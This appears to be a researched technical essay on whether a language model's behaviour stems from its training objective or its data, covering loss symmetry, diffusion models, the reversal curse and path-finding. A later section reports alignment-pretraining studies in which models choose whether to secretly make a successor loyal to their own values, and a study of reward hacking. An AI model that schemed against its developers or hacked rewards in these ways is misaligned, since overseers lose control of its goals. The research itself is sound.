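The best achievable loss is the same whether a model predicts text forwards or backwards, because the probabilities of the separate predictions multiply to the probability of the whole text. Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9. In the forward direction, each factor in "3 × 4 = 12" has a probability of 1/9 and the result is then certain, so the whole text has a probability of 1/81. In the backward direction, 12 of the 81 products end in 2, 4 of those 12 equal 12, and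 one of those 4 has 4 as its second factor. The first factor is then certain, so the probability is 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4, which is again 1/81. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for any fixed order of the tokens, including a scrambled one.

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) proves a version of this symmetry for networks, in which every setting of a network's parameters has a matching setting with the same loss on the reversed text. The theorem requires a tokenizer that cuts reversed text in the same places and a way to flip the numbering of positions. The proof also reverses the mask, the rule that stops each position from drawing on later ones. But when both the text and the mask are reversed, the network still predicts each word from the words that preceded it in the original, so the proof does little more than relabel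 the positions. It doesn't establish that a network with an ordinary mask would learn reversed text equally well.

Sahasrabudhe predicts indistinguishable learning curves for matched forward and backward runs, but reports no experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues had already measured a small gap. Their models with about 405 million parameters reached a final loss on English of 2.88 forwards and 2.902 backwards. On French the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a difference of 2.65%. The gap grew with context length. Luo and colleagues criticise the set-ups of earlier comparisons, including this one. Their own 27 models also did slightly better forwards than backwards, and did far worse on scrambled text.

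The log loss has the same minimum in every direction, yet real networks get closer to it in some directions than in others. One reason may be that some predictions are harder to compute. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from their product is very hard, even though the total uncertainty is the same in both directions. Luo and colleagues trace the differences between their models to Transformers' bias towards certain positions. According to Sahasrabudhe, the symmetry of the loss accounts for part of models' failure to recall facts in reverse, but a symmetric loss can't by itself explain why a model does better in one direction than the other.

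### Where the rewriting stops

Weighting and resampling can also lead to different results even when they have the same minimum. In the earlier mix of web pages and code, the two kinds of text pull each parameter in opposite directions at the best setting for equal shares, say by +1 and −1. If each step uses a single example, resampled data gives either pull with equal probability, so the variance is 1. Weights of 0.625 and 2.5 on the original data give a pull of +0.625 on 80% of steps and −2.5 on the other 20%. The average is still zero, but the variance is 1.56. In a toy problem with two minima, An and colleagues started a weighted run near the better minimum and it soon ended up at the worse one, while a resampled run stayed near the better one. Large language model runs average over many examples per step, which reduces the noise in both methods.

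Importance weights can also lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that when a network can separate the training data completely, the weights matter early in training but less and less over repeated passes. A language model that reads most of its text only once is far from the point where the weights lose their effect.

Rearranging text changes which tokens come before a prediction, but each position can still draw only on the tokens before it in the new order. Letting positions draw on each other in both directions, as masked diffusion models do, requires changing the network. A prefix language model allows this only among positions in the opening part of a text. The text and the log loss on the remainder can stay the same, so this is a change to the architecture. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents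 and Applications* (2025) reports that the developers of the CodeGen2 models tried a prefix language model and found no advantage for code.

Even changing only the order of the text may affect how a network learns to use its connections. Bavarian and colleagues rearranged documents to teach gap-filling to a model that had already finished pretraining on ordinary text. Only one of 16 attempts caught up with a model that had learned gap-filling from the start. That one needed 50 billion more tokens, with 90% of the documents rearranged and the full pretraining learning rate. They suggest that the model had settled into a pattern of attention that suits ordinary documents.

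Other methods add a penalty on something that isn't a token. Ding and colleagues train the network to estimate, at each token of a missing middle section, what fraction of the section is still to come. After the second of five tokens, the right answer is 0.6. They multiply the absolute difference between the estimate and the right answer by 0.1 and add it to the log loss. In controlled runs, this raised the average score on a gap-filling benchmark from 47.7% to 50.0% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 61.4% to 61.9% for one with 6.7 billion. Someone could instead write the fractions into the text as words, but that would be a different method. The log loss would train the network to match the whole distribution of possible fractions, whereas the absolute difference trains it to predict only their median, and the model would have to write out the fractions as it filled the gap.

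Nguyen, Karampatziakis and Chen (2023), in *Meet in the Middle*, train a forward and a backward model together and penalise them for disagreeing about each token. In "The capital of Denmark is Copenhagen.", the forward model predicts "Copenhagen" from the words before it, while the backward model sees only the full stop. Even two perfect predictors would disagree there, so the penalty pulls both models away from the training distribution, and the loss is no longer lowest when they match the text perfectly. No fixed reordering or reweighting of the text has the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method predicts text better than models trained on rearranged documents and fills gaps better.

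### A rule for stating what counts as objective

A workable convention is to count a change as data if a program could make it to the text before training starts, without using the network. This covers choosing, repeating, deleting, tagging, cutting and reordering text. Rules about which positions can draw on which others count as architecture. The objective is the loss computed from the network's outputs and the prepared text, together with any loss weights that are adjusted using the network during training. By this convention, gap-filling, conditional training and reversed text are changes of data, while unlikelihood training and the penalty for disagreement are changes of objective. DoReMi counts as both, because it changes the objective for its small model and the data for its large one.

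Some researchers will prefer to count the order of prediction as part of the objective. This is also coherent, and it makes gap-filling and reversed text changes to the objective rather than to the data. Under either convention, researchers making a claim about "the objective" should specify the penalty, the text after all preparation, and what each position can draw on. For McCoy and colleagues' finding, these would be log loss on the next token, mostly Internet text in its normal order, and a network whose positions draw only on earlier ones. If two procedures have the same minimum, as weighting and resampling do, researchers should also specify which one the developers ran.

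## Keeping the objective and changing the data

By that convention, developers change their data constantly but rarely change their objective. Some researchers argue that the data also determine almost everything about the finished model. If they are right, people who attribute a finding to next-token prediction have usually identified the wrong cause, because training on the same text with another objective would have produced much the same model.

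### The case for the dataset

Rohin Shah (2021), in *AN #156: the Scaling Hypothesis*, summarised an essay by Gwern Branwen on the idea that simple objectives produce ever more sophisticated behaviour as networks and datasets grow. Shah, then at DeepMind, concluded that the objective is relatively unimportant and the dataset much more important. In a comment on the same issue of the newsletter, Shah broke this down into four claims:

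1. Strong capabilities come cheaply only from pretraining on abundant data, so a competitive method of alignment will have to involve pretraining somewhere.
2. For any reasonable pretraining objective, some dataset of feasible size would produce an aligned model without further training.
3. Developers who don't control the dataset will get roughly similar models from any simple objective.
4. A language model need not be "trying" to predict the next word.

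The fourth claim concerns the common worry that a model really trying to predict well might persuade people to become more predictable, so that its later predictions improved. If developers had instead trained the model to restore hidden words, then by the same reasoning it would have a different aim and behave differently. If the objective makes little difference to the model, most of these forecasts of its behavior must be wrong.

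Shah gave three arguments for the second claim. If there are more training examples than parameters, the examples should roughly determine the parameters, just as enough equations determine their unknowns. Tens of bits of information go into choosing the objective and millions into the dataset, so "nearly all of the action is in the dataset". And for next-word prediction in particular, developers could have an aligned model write the text and train a new model on it, which ought to produce another aligned model. (Researchers call this distillation.)

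A reader replied with an analogy to programming languages. Any program that can be written in one general-purpose language can also be written in another, but one language can make a given program much shorter or easier to write. Similarly, a suitable dataset may exist for every objective, but some objectives make suitable datasets far more common or far easier to specify.

Shah agreed but still thought that the objective "basically doesn't matter" for alignment, as long as it was reasonable, while conceding that the argument didn't establish this. The reader then proposed a more exact question: for a fixed objective, what share of all datasets of a given size would lead to an aligned model? Shah answered that the datasets would need weighting by how easy they are to specify. Without weighting, the question is subject to "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method beats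 another on average over all possible problems.

After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker (2023) claimed in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that nearly all models with enough weights and training time converge to the same point if they learn from the same dataset, and that their behaviour depends on "your dataset, nothing else". Betker's examples are image generators. He reports that two very different architectures produce the same images, and that autoregressive generators produce the same images as diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it gradually. Autoregression and diffusion are different objectives, so the claim applies to the objective as well as the architecture.

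The post contains no measurements, but there is a reason to expect something like this. Once a model's divergence from the training distribution is zero, the architecture and optimizer can make no further difference on text of that kind. This reasoning applies to both autoregressive training and diffusion because they are designed to match the distribution of the data. An objective designed for another purpose would lead to a different model.

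### Bits and influence

The number of bits in a choice depends on how many alternatives the developer had, so it can be a poor guide to how much the choice matters. Switching from minimising the log loss to maximising it takes one bit, and the resulting network would give real text the lowest probability it could. Choosing the order of a million documents takes about 18.5 million bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orders), yet the order doesn't appear in the loss.

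The comparison with equations has a different weakness. Equations determine their unknowns only if they are consistent, and training examples contradict one another. In the earlier corpus, with nine "blue" skies to one "grey", the best prediction depends on the loss, and log loss is lowest when "blue" has a probability of 90%. Suppose instead that the penalty were one minus the probability of the word that occurred. With q as the probability of "blue", the total over ten sentences would be 9(1 − q) + q, or 9 − 8q, which is lowest when q is 100%. This loss is also simple and depends on the data, but a network that minimised it would always produce the most common continuation.

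The distillation argument therefore also relies on the log loss. Even with that loss, the copy may be faithful only on the kinds of text that the aligned model wrote.

Shah's second claim is about every possible dataset, whereas developers choose from a much narrower range. Suppose the fields in a district are all 19 to 21 metres wide but 10 to 100 metres long. Nearly all the differences in area then come from length, although area depends just as much on width. Likewise, if developers all train on similar web pages, the data will explain few of the differences between their models, even if each model depends heavily on those pages. The objective can also look unimportant if it varies little between models.

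Shah's third claim was about simple objectives and explicitly set aside those that encode human values. Korbak and colleagues found that all five of their alternatives to standard pretraining significantly reduced unwanted output, but by the convention above, only two of the five change the objective. Both use a classifier's score for every sentence, and such scores encode human values in a small way, so the results don't seem to contradict Shah's claim.

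### How one loss predicts another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared the influence of data with that of other parts of the recipe, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a network saved at various points in training). They measured each checkpoint's loss on two different texts and plotted one loss against the other. For a given recipe, the points lie close to a curve:

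L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two texts. E_x and E_y are estimates of the lowest losses the recipe could reach on them, and K and κ are constants fitted to the points. With more training, a network moves along the curve towards lower losses. The researchers then changed one part of the recipe, trained again from scratch and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve.

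The experiments used publicly available models as well as newly trained Llama (Transformer) and Mamba (state-space) networks, most of which had around 400 million parameters. The training text was FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), C4 (cleaned web pages) or a version of The Pile (a mixture of many sources). Changing the text moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it slightly, and changing the model size, passage length or optimizer settings made almost no difference.

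The table compares networks of about 420 million parameters after each had trained on about 8 billion tokens. The test losses are computed only on the correct answers to questions from five benchmarks.

| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
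| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama networks trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 predicted general text equally well, but their losses on the test answers differed by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba never changed the test loss by more than 0.16. The networks trained on The Pile predicted general text best but did worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, perhaps because educational web pages are more like exam questions.

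The datasets researchers use differ less than possible datasets do, but still enough to matter. The effect gets smaller as the datasets become more alike. For example, removing duplicates from The Pile moved the curve only a little.

These curves don't show how much computation a network needs to reach a given loss, which does depend on architecture and scale. They also don't capture most of what people mean by behaviour. On one set of science questions, Mamba never did better than chance, even though its loss followed the curve as closely as it did elsewhere. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether networks on the same curve have similar internal representations or behave alike.

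All the networks used standard losses, so the results rank data above the rest of the recipe but don't compare it with the objective. Some public models deviated from the curves, possibly because they use the same weights to read and predict tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite work in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relation between loss and accuracy.

### Learning from examples in text and in DNA

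A language model can often work out a rule from examples in its prompt and apply it to a new case without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Developers don't explicitly aim for it in ordinary pretraining, so it could come from the objective, the training text or both.

In earlier work, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial sequences and linked in-context learning to properties of the data that human language also has. The data had to be bursty, meaning that an item that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon, and skewed, with a few common items and many rare ones.

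Breslow and colleagues asked whether the ability requires language. They compared Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, with the Qwen3 family of text models. The largest models they tested were trained with similar amounts of computation, about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Evo2 and 3.2 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3.

The test used 100 rules that turn one eight-bit string into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. Each prompt contained 1 to 128 solved examples of a rule, followed by a new string. The two bit values appeared as two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2 and two randomly chosen digits for Qwen3. These symbols changed from trial to trial so that memorised patterns would help little.

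In both families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% right and the largest Qwen3 model nearly 35%. All of them beat a strategy of repeating the most common answer in the prompt, so they must have used the new string as well as the examples.

The two families were good at different rules. The largest Evo2 model copied the input string correctly in 62.5% of trials, and the largest Qwen3 model did so in 12.5%. On one rule that involved shifting bits right, Qwen3 scored 100% and Evo2 50%. Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo2 may be weak at shifts because they are very rare in DNA, where shifting a gene's letters by one place can destroy a protein. These comparisons are rough because each model had only eight trials per rule at each number of examples, so 62.5% is five out of eight.

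These results also don't establish that Evo2 is better at in-context learning. Long runs of a few symbols resemble DNA more than ordinary text, and Qwen3 copied without trouble when the examples came in a familiar layout. Qwen3's accuracy also rose sharply when the prompts used actual 0s and 1s, though it could then draw on the bit manipulation in its training text. The architectures differ too, since Evo2 combines attention with convolutions, which process neighbouring symbols together.

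Evo2's success shows that in-context learning doesn't depend on human language. But the result is compatible with a weaker version of the earlier explanation, because DNA also contains repeats and recurring patterns. Breslow and colleagues accept that language and genomes may share the properties that in-context learning requires.

The objective can't be sufficient without some such property. If every token in the training text were independent of the others, like successive rolls of a die, the best prediction would be the same whatever came before, so a network that fully minimised the log loss would ignore any examples in its prompt. This comparison can't show whether next-token prediction is necessary, because both families used it in training.

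### Documents about well-behaved AI

Data can also affect how a model acts when its interests seem to conflict with its developers' wishes. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice and colleagues, compares four 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and objective. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

One of the four models was trained on unfiltered text. For another, a program removed documents that discussed AI or depicted sinister artificial beings, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text. The remaining two were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and film plots. One model's synthetic documents depicted AI systems choosing to behave well in high-stakes situations, and the other's depicted AI systems choosing to behave badly.

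The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Most of the scenarios came from articles about AI safety, and for each of these the researchers had generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

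| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Changing about 1% of the text moved the result by 36 percentage points, with the objective, architecture and size held fixed. The effect carried over to scenarios without matching documents, although those scenarios had the same two-choice format. Documents about bad behaviour had a much weaker effect, which disappeared on the textbook scenarios. Perhaps the model had already learned most of what was in those documents from ordinary web text.

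All four models then had the same post-training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action in 9% of the article scenarios, against 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, the same documents can raise misalignment before post-training and lower it afterwards.

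The documents also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of training before post-training. This used about a tenth as much synthetic text and led to a final misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The researchers had the resources for only one training run per version of the text, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Instead, they varied the wording of the prompts and the order of the answers. The differences produced by documents about well-behaved AI are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the six-point increase from documents about bad behaviour could more easily be due to chance.

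### Where the effect fades

OpenAI's follow-up used documents from the same collection and trained three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (around 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on none. All three then had post-training for reasoning but no safety training, which might have obscured the effect of the documents.

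On the two-choice scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together, and closer still on the textbook scenarios. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the version trained on none. On one benchmark, the documents about bad behaviour led to the better score. On agentic tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

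The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may have made AI misbehaviour more salient, so that the model learned good conduct faster in later training. If so, the documents' topic mattered more than the behaviour they depicted.

Late timing alone probably doesn't explain why the effect was weaker than in *Alignment Pretraining*, where 500 million tokens of synthetic text at the end of training worked nearly as well as ten times as much spread throughout. Other possible explanations include the model's size, its post-training for reasoning and the kind of test. OpenAI's researchers also acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few for their model, that other kinds of documents might work better, and that documents like theirs might teach a model to recognise tests rather than to behave better.

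In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how much contrary data it takes to undo the effect of training on documents. Their models had to choose one of five ships for a trading voyage. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it, giving it a shorter round of training on 8,192 examples of the task. In every example, following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which motive was right.

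When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter. The rate fell to 13%. The documents contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens as these examples, so a prediction based on the number of bits would have been wrong. The examples had the advantage of coming last and taking the same form as the test.

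In conversation, the two models were hard to tell apart. Both could recite the charter and endorsed it about equally often. Someone who only asked the models about their motives would have concluded that the documents still had their full effect.

The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples clearly favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents' effect also depended on the method of post-training. In a third model, they raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the same kind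 of task without written reasoning.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar gap between what a model states and what it does. It used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is compatible with being aligned. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even in debates and under adversarial questioning. But the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment that appeared when the model learned to hack. Putting the same idea into the prompts while the model was learning to hack kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to hack.

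## Keeping the data and changing the objective

All of these experiments kept the objective fixed. A clean test of its influence would train two networks of the same size and architecture on the same text, with the same compute, and change only the objective. Published comparisons rarely meet this standard. The main alternative to next-token prediction is masked diffusion, and researchers who switch to it usually change the network too.

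### What masked diffusion changes

To train a masked diffusion model, a program picks a random number r between 0 and 1 for each passage and hides each token with probability r. The network reads the damaged passage and predicts the hidden tokens. With r = 0.3, the sentence about Denmark might become:

The capital of ____ is ____.

Suppose the network gives "Denmark" a probability of 0.02 and "Copenhagen" 0.05. The penalties are 3.91 and 3.00, as they would be in next-token prediction. The loss divides their sum by r, because heavily damaged passages contain more hidden tokens and would otherwise count for more. Dividing by the seven tokens as well gives 6.91 / (0.3 × 7), or 3.29. In general,

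L = −E[ (1/(rT)) · Σ log q(xᵢ | x̃) ]

where x̃ is the damaged passage, T is its number of tokens, the sum runs over the hidden positions, and E averages over passages and over the random choices. To write text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills in a few at a time. During training it practises predicting each token from many different combinations of the others, and left-to-right order is just one possibility among them.

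In masked diffusion, a program could hide the tokens before training starts. By the convention above, the method therefore changes the data (which tokens are visible and which are targets) and usually the architecture (positions attend to each other in both directions), while the penalty is still the log loss. Researchers who compare the two methods mostly use "objective" more broadly, to include what the network predicts and what it predicts from. Even then, they have to separate the objective from the change in attention.

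*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) compares two models trained on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. The paper presents the method of generation as the only variable, but the diffusion model also had two-way attention, an extra module that encodes how much of the text is hidden, and 31.6% more parameters. Its loss on new text was still falling after 20,000 steps, whereas the autoregressive model's began to rise after 14,000. Vicentino leaves open whether the method or the extra parameters caused this. The autoregressive model began 99.8% of its stories with "Once", while 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. However, the two models used different sampling procedures, and Vicentino lists a repetition penalty only for the diffusion model.

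Comparisons of large models are even less controlled. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on 12 trillion tokens was competitive with Qwen2.5 7B on several benchmarks. A strong model therefore doesn't need next-token prediction. But the two models differ in attention and training text as well as objective, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

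The attention pattern also affects how much the network has to learn. A network with two-way attention makes the same prediction whatever order the visible tokens arrived in, but a decoder-only network's prediction can depend on that order. Predicting a seven-token sentence in any order involves 448 different predictions for a network with two-way attention and about 13,700 for a decoder-only network, according to the formulas in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025).

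Diffusion doesn't require a particular architecture. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes it as a way of training and sampling from a network, and mentions Transformers for text and a state-space model for DNA. But the architecture does affect how diffusion performs. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), diffusion models that worked in blocks of 32 tokens needed 9.6 times as much training computation as autoregressive ones. Splitting the network into an encoder and a decoder reduced this to 7.8 times. Some of the extra computation that people attribute to the diffusion objective therefore comes from the network usually used with it.

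### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer questions that go from B to A, a failure known as the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on the invented sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" can complete that sentence, but often fails when asked who directed "A Journey through Time". Strong models can usually answer if the sentence is in the prompt.

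The first explanation was left-to-right prediction. Training on the sentence raises the probability of the title after the name, but answering the question requires predicting the name after the title. That prediction never comes up in training, so the loss never penalizes the network for getting it wrong. This explanation also depends on the data, because it assumes the text states the fact in only one order.

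The reversal curse is much weaker in masked diffusion models. The usual explanation is that hiding random tokens forces the network to predict A from B as well as B from A. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that this is incomplete. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the network on "____ is B", but the reverse question has the form "B is ____". The objective alone doesn't explain why training on the first form should help with the second.

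They analyse a Transformer with a single attention layer. When the network fills a gap at position i, a token B at position j adds the following amount to the score of A:

αᵢⱼ · Y(A,B)

Y(A,B) is the strength of B as evidence for A, which the network stores in its weights. The attention αᵢⱼ determines how much of that evidence reaches the gap. In many current networks, position affects only the attention, so Y(A,B) is the same wherever B appears. Suppose that training on "____ is B" raises Y(A,B) by 6, and that the attention from the gap to B is 0.5 in the trained order and 0.3 in the reverse order. The score of A then rises by 3 in the trained order and by 1.8 in the reverse order, which the network has never seen. An autoregressive network trained on "A is B" strengthens a different quantity, Y(B,A), which doesn't help it answer the reverse question.

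Jeon and colleagues prove that a small enough training step on the stored evidence in one order always lowers the loss in the other order. They also prove that the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated for two common ways of encoding position. For one of these, RoPE, the proof needs an assumption about the network's internal vectors that Jeon and colleagues don't claim holds in real models.

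They then trained one-layer networks on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order, and changed how the diffusion networks encoded position. The table gives results for sequences of ten tokens.

| Training method | Encoding of position | Accuracy in the trained order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion | Absolute: each position changes the token's stored content | 98.3% | 11.5% |
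| Masked diffusion | RoPE: relative position rotates the vectors that set attention | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked diffusion | ALiBi: distance adds a fixed amount to the attention score | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Autoregressive | In the style of GPT-2 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The three diffusion networks had the same objective and data, but their accuracy in the reverse order ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%. The objective and the architecture both contribute to this accuracy. Random masking trains the network to predict A from B, and the shared weights and relative positions determine how well that learning transfers to the other order. The proofs cover only a single layer. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, training on facts in one order also raised the probability of the right answer in the other, though it stayed below the probability in the trained order.

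Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested a method, taken from 2025 work by Pan and colleagues, that reduces the failure while keeping both the next-token loss and one-way attention. Each training example contained a damaged copy of a fact followed by an intact copy, and only the intact copy counted towards the loss:

____ is B. A is B.

When the network predicts A at the start of the second copy, it has already read B. The study compared this with masked training, in which a network with two-way attention fills in the gaps directly. The training text also gave many other facts in both orders, so that the networks could learn that the relations are reversible.

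| Facts | Masked training | Next-token prediction with a damaged copy first | Either method, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The figures are accuracies on reverse questions, on which ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero. In the last two rows, the two methods also used different pretrained networks, BERT-Large and the much larger Gemma-3 4B, so the gap between the methods may not come from the objective.

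In the right-hand column, the networks were still trained to predict B and the words for the relation, and the masked networks still had two-way attention. Neither the training nor the two-way attention helped unless the network also had to predict A from B. For masked training on the artificial relations, hiding A was not reliably enough, and B had to be hidden in some examples too.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states when predicting B from A and A from B. The states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't distinguish the link between them from links to certain other facts. They conclude that the network probably stores the two directions as separate entries, though the classifier could have missed a nonlinear link.

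This result is compatible with the shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe. In their one-layer analysis, predicting B from A and predicting A from B also use separate quantities, Y(B,A) and Y(A,B). The network uses the same Y(A,B) to fill the blank in both "____ is B" and "B is ____". The analysis also explains the zeros in the table, since nothing in training strengthens Y(A,B) if the network never has to predict A from B.

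Next-token prediction produces the reversal curse when the training text gives a fact in only one order. Developers can reduce the curse by preparing the same text differently, so the claim that next-token prediction causes it is too broad.

### A shortcut in path-finding

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, make a better case for tracing failures to the objective. They claim that training on the next token can fail to produce a good predictor in the first place. They distinguish this from the familiar criticism that small errors accumulate as a model writes. A model that gets 1% of tokens wrong has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens, but that is a problem with generating text, and the model may still have learned to predict each token well.

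Their task uses graphs in which several arms lead away from a starting point. Take a graph with two arms, 4 → 8 → 2 → 7 and 4 → 9 → 1 → 3. The prompt lists the links in random order and asks for the path from 4 to 7:

9→1, 2→7, 4→8, 1→3, 8→2, 4→9; from 4 to 7

The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. A person can find it by starting at 7 and working backwards. A network that writes from left to right has to choose between 8 and 9 before it has written the rest of the path.

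During training, the network receives the true earlier tokens at every step, a practice called teacher forcing. The table shows how this affects the three predictions after the starting point.

| Token to predict | Part of the answer already supplied | Simplest way to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | Trace the path back from 7 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | Find the link that starts at 8 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | Find the link that starts at 2 |

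A network can predict the last two tokens by looking up a single link, without planning a path. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it learns this shortcut quickly, after which those tokens provide no further training signal. Only the first choice still requires working out the whole path, and it provides very little signal. If the network needs five correct steps in a row and has ten candidate operations for each, there are 100,000 combinations. A combination with four correct steps does no better than one with none, so the network gets no signal for partial progress.

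A network that has learned only the shortcut can do no better than split its prediction evenly between 8 and 9, which gives a log loss of 0.69, while one that has learned the task has a loss of zero. The objective therefore has the right minimum, but training doesn't reach it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two Transformers and a Mamba network on 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, all three chose the right arm about as often as they would have by guessing, or one time in five when there were five arms. To test for the shortcut, they supplied a first step onto a random arm and let the network continue. It almost always followed that arm to its end, even when it didn't lead to the goal.

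They then removed the shortcut by replacing the true answer tokens in the input with a dummy token, so the networks had to predict the whole path from the prompt. In most cases this was too hard to learn even on the training graphs, but on some easier graphs the networks solved new examples as well. They learned the later steps first, which suggests that they were working backwards from the goal.

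The two architectures failed alike, so the failure isn't specific to Transformers. But Mamba and the Transformers all process text from left to right, which could be part of the cause. Bachmann and Nagarajan also found that networks trained with ordinary next-token prediction did far better when the answer was written backwards, as 7, 2, 8, 4. Each step then requires only one lookup. The objective therefore causes the failure only in combination with the order of the text.

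Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, looked for other changes that make the task learnable, training each network 11 times. Small decoder-only Transformers never succeeded on the original task. They succeeded in every run, on graphs with two to five arms, when the prompt kept the links of each arm together and put the question before the graph. Training still used next-token prediction and teacher forcing.

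Frydenlund also trained networks to predict only the first step, which removes the shortcut, and they still failed. So the difficulty is learning from the first step alone. The shortcut contributes indirectly, because a network that uses it to predict the other steps loses the help those steps could have given in learning the first.

When the links were fully shuffled, the only network to succeed reliably was a larger Transformer with two-way attention, trained to predict hidden tokens and given extra questions about the same graphs. It succeeded in at least 91% of runs for every number of arms. Networks that read the prompt with two-way attention but wrote the answer by next-token prediction succeeded in some runs, at best 45% with three arms. Frydenlund concludes that the problem comes from combining teacher forcing with a one-way autoregressive model. The results also depended heavily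 on the layout of the prompt.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to tasks with many right answers. In one, the network learns a set of parents and their children from examples that each list two children followed by their parent, then has to produce new examples of the same kind. The researchers compare this with inventing a joke, where the writer has to think of the punchline first even though it comes last.

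The natural method is to choose a parent and then two of its children. With 10 parents and 100 children each, this requires learning 1,000 links. Under next-token prediction, the network is given both children before it predicts the parent, so predicting the parent is easy and doesn't teach the network to plan. It then has to learn the roughly 100,000 pairs in which one child can follow another.

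Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, distinct from each other and absent from the training data. Adding the dummy-token method to next-token training raised this share nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. This is close to a clean test of the objective, because the network, training examples and left-to-right generation stayed the same. In a separate comparison of small models, diffusion training scored up to five times as high as next-token prediction, while the dummy tokens helped little or not at all.

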